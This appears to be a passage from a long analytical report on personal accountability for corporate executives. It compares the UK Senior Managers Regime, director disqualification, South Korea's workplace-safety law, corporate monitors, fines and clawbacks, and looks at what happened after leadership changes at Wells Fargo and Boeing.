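| Real precautions, which the board ignores | $200,000 |
| Real precautions, which the board takes into account | $40,000 |
| No precautions, but paperwork that convinces the board | $100,000 |

Giving executives credit for trying to prevent compliance failures helps only if the board can tell real precautions from ones that exist only on paper. If it can't, an executive can get most of the same protection by keeping thorough records, probably with much less effort.

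### The UK Senior Managers Regime

The UK has gone further than most countries in making senior managers personally accountable. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, aims to prevent both excuses. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct.

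Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting and must have a written statement of their responsibilities. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, the "duty of responsibility" allows a regulator to penalize a manager who did not take such steps. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager ordered the breach or knew of it, so in principle the threat also covers failures that executives merely tolerated. A firm hiring a senior manager must also get references covering the previous six years, which makes it harder for managers to hide a poor record when they change employers.

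In the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms surveyed said the rules had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The main problem with these figures is that regulated firms were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules, and the Authority itself advises caution for this reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered less than 10% of the relevant institutions, but this matters less because about 120 firms are enough for a fair estimate if they are typical.

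A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, avoids that problem because it questioned bank employees. The share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence, though the mix of employees surveyed changed over those years and nobody surveyed a comparable group outside the regime. The survey also measures staff opinions of their leaders, not how often the banks break the law.

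Interviews with people working under the regime gave a more mixed picture. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, Hickman and Brener (2025) found that interviewees agreed documentation and accountability had improved, but did not agree on whether culture had. Interviewees thought that firms had worked very hard on the rules in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. An earlier article, *Reforming Bank Culture* (Hickman, 2023), concluded that the regime was fit for purpose in principle but was falling short in practice.

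### How often UK regulators carry out the threat

Spotlight on Corruption found that the FCA fined individuals in only 13% of the cases in which it fined firms between 2013 and 2022. That period includes three years before the regime began, and some of the other cases may have involved no individual who deserved a fine. The lack of individual penalties is harder to excuse in the money-laundering cases, where the FCA fined 17 banks a total of £777 million but took action against only one individual, even though the failures at seven of the banks had continued after the regime began.

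Ryder, Johnson and colleagues (2023) report in *Review of the senior managers & certification regime* that the FCA opened 71 investigations into senior managers between 2016 and 2022. It had closed only 24 of them by the end of that period. Spotlight on Corruption calculates that just 6% of the FCA's investigations under the regime had led to any enforcement action. That figure is low partly because many investigations were unfinished. Slow cases also weaken deterrence, since an executive may retire before a penalty arrives.

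The best-known penalty was imposed on Jes Staley, who tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower in 2016 while chief executive of Barclays. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 but judged him fit to stay in his post. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system. If an executive has a 30% chance of being caught and then a 13% chance of being fined, a fine as large as Staley's is an expected loss of about £25,000. Fines of this size can hardly deter a senior banker, so any deterrence has to come from the fear of losing the job and the career.

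Ryder and colleagues argue that the regime cannot deter misconduct while penalties are so rare, slow and light. By their figures, the FCA fined 28 individuals in the year to March 2014 and none in the year to March 2023. Spotlight on Corruption, apparently counting differently, found that the number halved between 2013 and 2022. The regime did not cause all of the decline, because fines had already fallen to 17 in the last year under the old rules. But it did not bring the increase in enforcement its supporters had expected. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal commentary from 2026, notes that regulators had still not brought a case under the duty of responsibility.

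The people whom Hickman and Brener interviewed seemed to think that the lack of enforcement mattered little, except for the signal it sends. This would make sense if the regime works mainly by settling who is responsible for what. After important meetings, the PRA increasingly asks a firm to name the senior manager who will deal with each risk it has identified, and about 70% of its supervisors said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A manager named as responsible for a problem may fix it to avoid an awkward conversation next quarter, without thinking about fines. If so, the improvements that firms report are stronger evidence for the effect of clear responsibilities than for the effect of threatened punishment.

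### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and the regulators now want to halve the administrative burden of the rules. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) says that several of the legal requirements bring no further improvement in governance or conduct. Many of the complaints concern the companion Certification Regime, under which firms must confirm every year that staff below senior level are fit for their jobs. Some firms told the Treasury that this required thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate had become a formality. These firms would benefit from lighter rules, but the paperwork they describe is the kind that protects people without changing much.

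The first changes took effect in April 2026, after consultations in July 2025. One matters for removal because forced exits often leave an interim executive in charge. A firm that loses a senior manager unexpectedly can appoint a stand-in without approval and now has 12 weeks to apply for it. Previously, the firm needed the regulator's decision within that time. In return, the stand-in has to meet the conduct rules for senior managers. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS12/26* (2026), firms can use this arrangement when a manager leaves over poor performance.

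In October 2026 the regulators proposed larger changes, summarized in the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The changes would abolish the Certification Regime and let firms fill some senior posts, such as head of internal audit, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that this could let unsuitable people into these posts. Chief executives, finance chiefs and board chairs would still need approval, and the duty of responsibility would stay, so the changes would do little to alter the threat of personal penalties for the people at the top. The changes depend on a Financial Services and Markets Bill that was before the House of Commons in November 2026, and the regulators hope they will take effect in the second half of 2027.

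### Disqualifying directors

Disqualification is a more serious threat than most fines because it stops a person from being a director of any company, regardless of the board's wishes or the size of their severance. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can ask a court to disqualify a director whose company has broken competition law. The CMA can instead accept a promise from the director not to serve, which has the same legal effect as a court order.

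The CMA seldom used this power until it adopted a new strategy. Spotlight on Corruption counts three disqualifications before 2019 and 26 afterwards, and 16 of the 29 directors had worked for large firms. This shows that a regulator can penalise executives of large companies when it tries to. By contrast, 90% of the bans the FCA published against directors went to people at small and medium-sized firms.

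Ryder and colleagues think that these disqualifications are likely to be a much stronger deterrent than the FCA's few penalties. That is plausible, particularly for price-fixing, which individual managers must arrange and maintain. But they give no figures on whether cartels became rarer after 2019, and such figures would be hard to interpret because nobody knows how many cartels go undetected. Disqualification can also be slow. The Insolvency Service, which handles directors of failed companies, took five years to get orders against former executives of the construction company Carillion.

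### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

The threat is harsher in South Korea, where executives can go to prison. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, prosecutors can respond to a death at work by charging owners and chief executives who failed to put proper safety measures in place. According to the law firm Daeryun, the penalty is at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. The Act at first covered only workplaces with 50 or more staff, but it was written to extend to those with five or more from January 2024.

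Workplace deaths are also a better measure of compliance than most used in research on removing executives, because a firm can't easily hide a death. Kim (2024) reports that these deaths fell by 7.1% in 2023. It was the second yearly fall in a row, and some analysts credited the Act, but the government declined to do so.

The government has good reason for its reluctance. Even if the 2023 total was as low as 500, a fall of 7.1% means about 38 fewer deaths. *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports only 12 fewer at workplaces large enough for the Act to apply, so most of the improvement happened where chief executives did not yet face the new penalties. Small firms may have become more careful because they knew the Act would later apply to them, or something else may have made work safer everywhere.

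Deaths also vary a good deal from year to year without any change in the law. Asia Business Daily's *Industrial Accident Deaths 1000→500* (2021) shows a 12% drop, from 971 in 2018 to 855 in 2019, well before the Act. The later statistics may cover different kinds of accident, so the totals are not directly comparable. The amount of dangerous work changes too. Jung Jin-woo, a professor of safety engineering, told BizHankook that construction deaths had not really fallen if one allows for the sharp drop in building work and workers. Kang Tae-sun, a professor of safety management, was more favourable. He thought it too early to judge the Act, but pointed out that deaths had not risen when employment recovered after the pandemic.

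The original limit of 50 staff would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could test whether deaths per worker fell more after January 2022 in workplaces just above the limit than in those just below it. They would have to check that firms had not split up sites or moved dangerous work to small contractors to stay under the limit.

Construction firms responded to the Act by appointing chief safety officers, BizHankook reports, and Jung says that spending on safety rose significantly. He finds it troubling that deaths did not fall much in response. Some of the effort seems to have gone into protecting chief executives. A few weeks after the Act took effect, safety managers told Asia Business Daily that they were preparing files to shield the chief executive from prosecution (*Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*). One complaint in the article was that everyone was looking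 for ways to avoid responsibility after an accident, so nothing changed in practice. These are early anecdotes, and the documents may have improved since, but one would expect this behaviour if prosecutors judge precautions largely by the paperwork.

### Reviews of research on deterrence

The broadest evidence comes from reviews that pool many studies of corporate offending. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues gathered published and unpublished research on new laws, inspections, punishment and gentler measures in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014). The ten studies that compared punishment with offending by companies showed no significant effect when combined, according to CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Department of Justice profile. But regulation had a small but consistent deterrent effect on offending by individuals, according to Simon Goudie's plain-language summary of the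 review.

*What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016) later combined 80 estimates from 58 studies. The researchers sorted the measures into laws, punishment, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Among the measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant effect. They recommend an approach close to the criminologist John Braithwaite's "responsive regulation", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties if the firm does not cooperate. Removing or disqualifying an executive would then be one of the last steps, and would mainly serve to make the earlier ones credible.

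These findings don't show that punishment fails. The ten studies were cross-sectional, so they compared different companies at one time, and the companies that have been punished tend to be those that offend most, which could hide a real benefit. Results for companies also provide little evidence about the threat to an executive personally, who may fear disgrace much more than shareholders fear a fine. Braithwaite praises the 2016 review's thoroughness in a comment titled *In Search of Donald Campbell*, but notes the limits of most of the review's tests. Both reviews are old, and the researchers published a protocol for an updated one in 2020.

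Experiments can avoid the selection effect by asking managers how likely they would be to commit a hypothetical offence and varying the penalty at random. If managers who read about a prison sentence are less willing to offend than those who read about a fine, the penalty must be the reason. The weakness is that managers' answers don't affect their pay, and most managers know what they ought to say.

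### Caution, refused posts and concealment

Opponents of personal penalties argue that frightened executives avoid worthwhile risks, turn down difficult jobs and hide problems. A survey of 60 senior managers at 25 banks by the trade body UK Finance, described in Mondaq's *banks are now less likely to take risks*, gives some evidence that banks became more careful about risk. This may be a success, since the regime followed a crisis that reckless banks had helped to cause. Showing that the caution is excessive would require knowing which loans or products the banks gave up and whether those would have done more good than harm. The PRA also found that managers' early nervousness had faded as they got used to the rules.

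The evidence on whether people refuse senior posts is similar. Hickman and Brener heard concerns about recruiting and keeping staff, and people told the PRA that firms might avoid risk by proposing candidates who resembled earlier ones. Firms still made 1,360 applications for approval in the year to September 2020, so there was no general shortage of willing candidates, but this figure doesn't show whether the best people stayed away. Their absence would matter most at a firm in trouble, where a capable successor might hesitate to take responsibility for problems someone else created.

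Concealment is the most serious of these objections, because it can make a penalty counterproductive. Suppose the chief executive in the first example discovers that subordinates have broken the law. If the executive stays silent, the chance of detection is 30% and the expected loss is $1.5 million. Reporting the violation makes detection certain and raises the expected loss to $5 million, so silence saves the executive $3.5 million. If boards become twice as likely to remove executives, that saving doubles to $7 million. The tougher threat therefore gives the executive more reason to prevent violations, but also more reason to hide any that have already happened.

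The UK figures are consistent with some concealment but do not prove it. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, who held some 7,850 posts. That is roughly one a year for every 2,200 posts, which the PRA called modest. Senior managers may rarely break the rules, or employers may settle some cases informally because they know a formal finding could end a colleague's career. The PRA also found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their references.

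The regime provides some protection against this. Senior managers must disclose anything regulators would reasonably expect to know, so hiding a problem is itself a breach. Each firm must also make a named manager responsible for its whistleblowing arrangements. Staley's case shows why whistleblowers need such protection, and how mild the consequences could be for a chief executive who tried to identify one.

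Boards can reduce the incentive to hide problems by treating executives who report them more leniently. In the example with the tougher board, outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering a violation, and the executive then has a 50% chance of being removed. Concealment therefore carries a 15% chance of removal, so reporting is safer only if the board removes fewer than 15% of the executives who come forward. A harsher penalty for concealment or a higher chance of detection would raise that limit. Executives also have to believe that the board will keep to this policy when the violation is in the news and shareholders want someone removed.

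## How does removal compare with monitors, fines and pay penalties?

The evidence for corporate monitors is stronger than the evidence for removal, but much of their benefit seems to fade once they leave. US companies required to have a monitor committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than comparable offenders while the monitor was in place. Companies that settled without a monitor showed no such improvement. Fines on large companies have usually been very small relative to the companies' size. Pay penalties reach the executives who could have prevented the offence, but taking back a bonus does little by itself when the chance of detection is low.

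### Violations while a monitor is in place

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the US Department of Justice made with listed companies between 2001 and 2019. Prosecutors required a monitor in 59 of them. The company pays the monitor, who stays for about two and a half years on average and reports to the prosecutors. Some monitors can only advise, while others can force the company to change how it works.

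The researchers took each company's penalties from Violation Tracker, the database that the Radboud thesis also used, and followed them from before the offence until after the agreement had ended. In simplified form, their model is:

log(1 + violations) = firm effect + year effect + stage of the case + m × (monitor in place) + a × (monitor gone) + size, debt and other measured traits + error

While the monitor was there, further violations at monitored companies fell by an estimated 18% to 25% relative to the other companies, depending on which other settlement terms the researchers allowed for. After the monitor left, the estimated differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

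All 193 companies faced the threat of prosecution while their agreements ran. The agreements lasted about as long with a monitor (31 months on average) as without one (30 months), so that threat can't explain why the monitored companies did better.

Gallo and colleagues convert the percentage reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. That seems too high, because they apply the percentage to the 46 violations that the average company committed over 20 years, while a monitor stays for less than three years. The average company committed about 2.3 violations a year, so a monitor would prevent one or two during that time.

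Most of these violations also had little to do with the offence that led to the monitor's appointment. Foreign bribery was the most common reason for appointing a monitor, but 62% of the recorded violations concerned employment or environmental law. Excluding violations of the kind that had led to the settlement hardly changed the result. Monitors may improve compliance throughout a company, or other regulators may go easier on a company that already has a monitor.

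### Could something else explain the improvement?

Prosecutors tended to assign monitors to worse offenders, and those companies more often had to make other reforms at the same time. Companies with the largest settlement payments were 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to get a monitor than companies with the smallest. Settlements required changes to the board at 78% of the monitored companies, compared with 40% of the others.

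The researchers dealt with this by comparing companies with similar size, payments, board independence, required board changes and records of voluntary disclosure, and found a reduction of 23% to 25%. Reweighting the unmonitored companies to resemble the monitored ones on a different list of traits gave 25% to 32%. Matching settlements by the wording of their compliance terms gave 18% or 19%, although those estimates were statistically weaker. The two groups also had similar trends in violations before the settlement, and which companies got monitors depended partly on which administration was in office, which has little to do with how a company behaves. This work is more careful than most research on removal.

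Recorded violations may have fallen at monitored companies partly because regulators inspected them less. Gallo and colleagues counted inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant difference between companies with and without monitors while the monitors were in place. But among companies that the agency ever inspected, they estimated about 23% fewer inspections at monitored companies, a difference as large as the fall in violations. This difference could be real or due to chance, and the researchers did not check inspections by the agencies that enforce employment law. However, monitors also uncover violations, which would make the true improvement larger than the recorded one.

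The study's main gap for a comparison with removal is that changes of chief executive are not among the listed controls or matching variables in its tests of later violations. The researchers recorded whether each company had changed its chief executive between the offence and the year before the settlement, but they used this only to predict which companies would get a monitor. The omission probably matters little for changes made before the settlement, because 61% of monitored companies and 59% of the others had a new chief executive by then.

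Later changes of chief executive are a bigger worry, because the measure misses any who left in the year of the settlement, when Garrett and colleagues found the highest turnover. If monitors push out executives who would otherwise have stayed, some of the benefit that the study attributes to monitors may come from removal.

### After the monitor leaves

Some of the benefit of a monitor probably disappears after the monitor leaves, but the data can't show whether all of it does. Gallo and colleagues conclude that violations return to their earlier level. In their main analysis, however, monitored companies still had about 9% fewer violations after the monitor left, relative to the others, and the true figure could plausibly range from 26% fewer to 12% more. In one matched comparison, the reduction was 25% during the monitor's stay and 14% afterwards. In another, it was 27% and 2%.

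The researchers attribute the fading to a decline in the company's commitment to compliance. They measured commitment by how often executives used words related to ethics and compliance when answering questions on calls with investors. Their use of these words rose by 24% to 28% at monitored companies, relative to the others, while the monitor was there. The researchers report that it then fell back, but the estimates in their table are slightly higher after the monitor left than before, though less precise. Executives at monitored companies may also mention compliance more simply because investors ask about it.

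The improvement in this measure lasted longer when the monitor had prior experience or stayed longer. Neither factor was significantly related to the number of violations. With only 59 monitored companies, the researchers could easily have missed such a link, so prosecutors still have some reason to prefer experienced monitors.

Other terms of the settlements may have had more lasting effects. Companies that had to change their boards had about 19% fewer violations during probation and 15% fewer afterwards than companies that did not, after allowing for the monitor. Companies that had to change their accounting or internal controls had about 26% fewer in both periods. The board changes included new committees, new reporting duties and more independent directors, so a company could often make them without removing anyone.

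These results are weaker than the one for monitors, because the researchers designed their comparison around monitors. Companies with an accounting requirement already had about 19% fewer violations before the settlement took effect, so the requirement can't have caused most of the gap. The results for board changes have less of this problem. Such changes would plausibly last, since a new audit committee stays after the monitor leaves.

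### What a monitor costs

Gallo and colleagues estimate that the average monitor costs the company $30 million to $50 million, including the lawyers and accountants on the monitor's team. One reportedly cost $130 million. The median settlement payment in their sample was $17 million, so a monitor would cost many companies more than the settlement did.

If a monitor's stay prevents one or two violations, preventing each one costs at least $15 million. That is hard to justify for violations that bring routine employment or environmental penalties. The expense may be well worth it if the monitor also makes another large bribery scheme less likely, but such schemes are too rare for a sample of this size to show whether it does.

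Monitors may also reduce innovation. After the monitor left, companies applied for 43 fewer patents than unmonitored companies, relative to earlier trends, and the estimated value of their patents was 56% lower. Monitored companies also spent less on research while the monitor was there, which could explain why the drop in patents came later. None of these estimates meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, it gives managers a reason to drop the monitor's reforms as soon as they can.

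### Fines and convictions

Fines are cheaper to administer than monitors, but they have often been too small to change companies' behavior much. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) cites Brandon Garrett's calculation that fines on listed companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of the company's market value. Adding restitution and the surrender of profits raises this to 0.09%, which is $45 million for a company worth $50 billion. In 47% of the 255 cases Garrett examined, there was no criminal fine.

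Even record fines rarely make a company's share price fall on the day they are announced. Facebook's shares rose by 1.8% when the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion in 2019. Investors usually react earlier, when they first learn that the authorities are likely to act, so the lack of a fall on the day is weak evidence that they are indifferent to the fine. Coffee accepts this, and thinks that companies fear bad publicity more than the fine.

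A low chance of detection weakens fines further. Coffee cites research by Eugene Soltes, who examined the internal records of several large multinationals and estimated at least two instances of misconduct per company per week. The companies Gallo and colleagues studied averaged 2.3 recorded violations a year. If the two groups were comparable, the authorities would be penalizing roughly one instance in 45. Many of the unpenalized instances were probably too minor to interest a regulator, so the proportion should be higher for serious offences.

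The monitor study also roughly tests what settlements achieve without a monitor. At the unmonitored companies, violations were about 12% higher during probation and 3% higher afterwards than in the years before the offence ended, and neither difference was significant. Most of these companies had made payments and promised to improve their compliance programmes. Closer scrutiny after the settlement could have hidden a modest improvement by detecting more violations, but a large and lasting improvement seems unlikely.

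This fits earlier research, in which ten pooled studies of corporate punishment showed no significant deterrent effect. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, argues from such findings for detecting more offences and responding with a mix of measures that includes punishment. He would also hold everyone responsible to account, including executives, company divisions and outside firms such as auditors, though mostly without criminal penalties.

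Coffee instead concludes from the same weak record that corporate penalties could deter if they were larger and reached the right people, and that prosecutors need the threat of them to make companies report offences and identify those responsible. The two positions are hard to test against each other because fines large enough to worry a big company have been rare. Neither side disputes that small, infrequent penalties have little effect, which is what the null results show.

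### Clawbacks and withheld pay

Pay penalties fall on executives rather than on shareholders, who bear corporate fines even though few of them could have prevented the offence. A clawback recovers pay an executive has already received, while the company holds deferred pay for some years so that the board can cancel it if a violation is discovered.

The executive in the previous section stands to gain $2 million in bonuses from a violation, has a 30% chance of being caught, and faces an expected loss of $1.5 million from possible removal. If the company always recovers the bonuses after detection, the clawback adds 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, to the expected loss. The total expected loss is then $2.1 million, which is more than the executive stands to gain.

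Without the threat of removal, the same clawback would leave the executive $1.4 million ahead on average. Taking back only the gain can't deter a purely calculating executive unless detection is certain, because the executive keeps the money whenever the violation goes undetected. Deferred pay can be a stronger deterrent because the board can cancel more than the executive gained. In this example, putting $7 million at risk would be enough to deter the violation even if the executive kept the job. But the violation has to be discovered before the pay falls due, and a ten-year price-fixing agreement would outlast a three-year deferral.

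Federal prosecutors have rarely used pay penalties against top executives. Garrett and colleagues (2018) found that settlements that dealt with pay usually changed the incentives of lower-level employees or required the company to recover bonuses from employees who broke the rules. These settlements did not change the pay of chief executives.

Coffee proposes that a company convicted of a serious crime should withhold incentive pay from its senior managers as a group while it is on probation. His example is a junior manager who bribes foreign officials while senior managers are dimly aware of it and do nothing. Prosecutors could rarely convict the senior managers, who are in the best position to stop the bribes. Withholding their incentive pay would give them a reason to look into suspected misconduct, and nobody would have to prove what each of them knew. He also argues that incentive pay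 encourages excessive risks, and that a convicted company has not earned a reward for performance.

This proposal works poorly after a removal. If the board has already dismissed the chief executive, the successor loses the pay, despite perhaps having joined to fix the problems, and good candidates might refuse the job. The dismissed executive loses nothing unless the company can also recover earlier pay. Withholding pay therefore suits companies that have kept their leaders, and a company that has removed them would do better to use clawbacks. Coffee argues from incentives and does not test whether companies that impose such penalties later commit fewer violations.

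### Justice Department policy

The Justice Department's approach to monitors has changed with the administration. Under 2008 guidance, a monitor's main task was to judge whether the company had adopted and implemented a compliance programme. Under President Obama, about a third of agreements required a monitor. In 2018, under President Trump, the department told prosecutors to appoint fewer monitors and limit what they examined. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco partly reversed this in memos in 2021 and 2022. She told prosecutors to consider a monitor case by case, particularly where a company's culture needed serious reform, and to select monitors more openly. Because the policy rests on memos, a later administration can change it quickly, so a company should check that the 2022 position still applies before relying on it.

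Since 1999, US prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company have considered its own remedial steps, and in 2015 the Justice Department added the accountability of culpable individuals to the factors they weigh. Yet disciplining people does not seem to make a company less likely to get a monitor. In Gallo and colleagues' data, neither a new chief executive nor the dismissal of people involved in the offence significantly affected the chance of getting one. Voluntarily disclosing the offence lowered that chance by about 18 to 22 percentage points.

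### Bristol-Myers Squibb

These tools can be used together, as they were at Bristol-Myers Squibb. In 2005 the drug maker signed a deferred prosecution agreement to settle charges that it had conspired to commit securities fraud. The agreement split the posts of chief executive and chairman and allowed a monitor to require any step he believed necessary for the company to comply. The monitor reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and senior managers could not see his reports until the department had reviewed them.

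According to Gallo and colleagues, the monitor then uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original charges. In 2006 he asked for the chief executive's replacement, and the company dismissed the chief executive. The company also pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government.

The threat of prosecution gave the board a strong reason to do what the monitor asked. The monitor could also see what was happening inside the company, which outsiders usually can't. A removal that follows such an investigation is more likely to be for the right reason than one that follows bad publicity. It is also less likely to relieve the pressure for reform, because the monitor is still there when the successor arrives. But this doesn't show that the company complied better afterwards, and few monitors have had such wide powers.

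### Comparing the tools

| Tool | What it changes | How long any benefit lasts | Evidence on later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Who runs the company | For as long as the successor acts differently | Conflicting results from a few studies, with weak controls for selection |
| Monitor | How closely an outsider watches the company | Mostly while the monitor is there | 18% to 25% fewer, with careful matching (Gallo and colleagues) |
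| Required changes to boards or accounting | The company's structure and controls | Possibly beyond the end of the agreement | Fewer violations, but a weaker comparison (Gallo and colleagues) |
| Fine or conviction | The company's costs, which shareholders bear | No clear benefit | No significant effect in ten pooled studies |
| Clawback or withheld pay | What executives gain or lose | While the company can still recover or cancel the pay | An argument about incentives, without a test (Coffee) |

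None of these studies directly compares removal with another tool. Gallo and colleagues compared companies that had all settled criminal cases, while most studies of removal looked at companies after restatements or antitrust offences. A 20% fall in violations of every kind isn't comparable to a change in the chance of a second restatement, so the table compares the quality of the evidence more reliably than the size of the effects.

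Researchers could use existing data to make a first direct comparison of removal and monitors. About 36 of the 59 monitored companies had changed their chief executive before the year of the settlement, as had about 74 of the 126 unmonitored companies with the necessary records. Researchers could check whether violations fell most at companies with both a monitor and a new chief executive, and whether the improvement at those companies lasted longer after the monitor left. The groups would be small, and researchers would first have to establish which of the former chief executives had left because of the offence.

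## What happened at firms that removed their leaders?

Removing the chief executive cannot explain most of what happened later in any of the five cases here. Controls seem to have improved at Wells Fargo, Siemens and the Peach Bottom nuclear station, but each was under pressure from an outside authority for years. Boeing had another serious failure four years after its chief executive left. Binance's founder stepped down as chief executive but kept his shares, so he may still have had the most influence over the company.

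Famous cases are not a representative sample, because courts and journalists mostly document firms where something went badly wrong, often twice. Much less is written about a firm that replaced its chief executive and then stayed out of trouble. All five firms also changed leaders, so we can't compare them with a similar firm that kept its chief executive. But case histories do show the order of events, which the statistical studies mostly don't show.

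### Wells Fargo

In September 2016 two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined Wells Fargo $185 million over accounts its employees had opened without customers' permission. John Stumpf, the chief executive, retired five weeks later, after hostile hearings in both houses of Congress. Because he was 63, the usual age rule would probably count his departure as an ordinary retirement. The board cancelled or recovered about $69 million of his pay, and in 2020 a regulator banned him from banking for life.

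His successor, Tim Sloan, had worked at the bank for almost 30 years and was already its second-in-command. More scandals emerged under him, including unnecessary insurance charged to car-loan customers and improper mortgage fees, and regulators fined the bank another $1 billion in April 2018. Most of that conduct had begun under Stumpf, so the fine shows little about how the bank behaved under Sloan. Sloan stepped down in March 2019, two weeks after a hostile hearing and public criticism from the bank's main supervisor. An interim chief executive served until October, when Charles Scharf, an outsider, took over.

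By then the Federal Reserve had imposed a penalty that did not depend on who ran the bank. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank was also to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, according to the Fed's announcement, which is cited in a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats. Before the limit could be lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of those changes (Federal Reserve, 2025).

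A growth limit costs little at first and more every year. If a bank with assets A would otherwise have grown at a rate g and earns a profit of r on each dollar of assets, the profit it gives up in year t is:

forgone profit = r × A × ((1 + g)^t − 1)

Assuming $1.95 trillion in assets, a 1% return and an invented growth rate of 4% a year, the limit would have cost the bank about $0.8 billion in the first year and $6.2 billion in the seventh, or about $24 billion in total. That is more than a hundred times the fines of 2016. The real cost was probably lower, because a bank that can't grow can still move into more profitable business or return money to its shareholders. Even so, the bank could not treat the limit as a one-off expense, as it could a fine, and the limit stayed in place after the bank appointed a new chief executive.

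A growth limit has no effect on a firm that doesn't want to grow, and it hurts shareholders and customers who can't get loans. In 2020 the Fed relaxed Wells Fargo's limit so that the bank could lend more to small businesses during the pandemic. A condition such as "improve governance" also leaves the regulator to decide when the firm has done enough.

Wells Fargo's later record is mixed. A regulator fined the bank $250 million in 2021 for being too slow to compensate customers and fix its controls, and in December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts. Some of that conduct took place under Scharf. The House Democrats' letter also lists a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. On 3 June 2025 the Fed announced that it had voted unanimously to lift the growth limit, though Reg Report's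 *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) notes that the other parts of the 2018 order stayed in force.

InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) calls the decision a major win for Scharf. He may deserve some credit, since the cap was in force for the last 14 months of Sloan's tenure and the bank did not satisfy the Fed under him. But Scharf needed more than five and a half years to do so, so 14 months was too short a time to judge Sloan fairly.

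The better explanation is that the Fed's limit gave every chief executive the same overriding task. When Stumpf left, there was no such limit, and 16 months later the Fed still found enough wrong to impose one. Scharf may also have contributed by carrying out the work. The Fed's decision is evidence about the bank's governance and controls, but it does not show how much violations fell.

### Boeing

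Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A new flight-control system had repeatedly pushed both planes' noses down. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of misleading the regulators who approved the plane. The board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, in December 2019. Boeing announced that he had resigned, and that the board had decided a change was necessary to restore confidence and repair relations with regulators and customers. These reasons concern reputation, though the board may also have wanted to change how the company worked.

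David Calhoun, the chairman, took over in January 2020. He had been on the board since 2009, throughout the development of the 737 Max. A year later Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and families. The criminal penalty was $244 million. Prosecutors did not require a monitor, partly because they had concluded that the deception was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

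If the prosecutors were right, Muilenburg neither ordered nor helped with the deception, so his dismissal did not remove anyone responsible for it. In 2022, however, he paid $1 million to settle SEC claims that after the crashes he had misled investors about the plane's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the claims.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight. The company's probation under the 2021 agreement ended days later (MPR News, *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution*, 2024). The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Factory workers had opened the panel in September 2023 to repair rivets and closed it without putting the bolts back or recording the work. The board blamed Boeing for not giving its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

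The Justice Department (2024) told the court in a letter on 14 May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement. The paragraphs it listed include several from the agreement's attachment on compliance, so the alleged breach concerned Boeing's programme for preventing fraud, not the bolts, although news reports mentioned the two together. Boeing told the press that it had honoured the terms. According to Fortune (2024), the breach exposed Boeing to prosecution for any federal crime the government knew of, including the original fraud.

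The rest of the legal record doesn't settle whether Boeing had really failed to reform, because no court tried the question of what its compliance programme had lacked. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July 2024, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the government signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality and to hire an independent consultant. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, an appeal court ruled on the victims' families' challenges on 31 March 2026, holding that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement and that prosecutors had not violated the victims' rights law in making the 2025 one.

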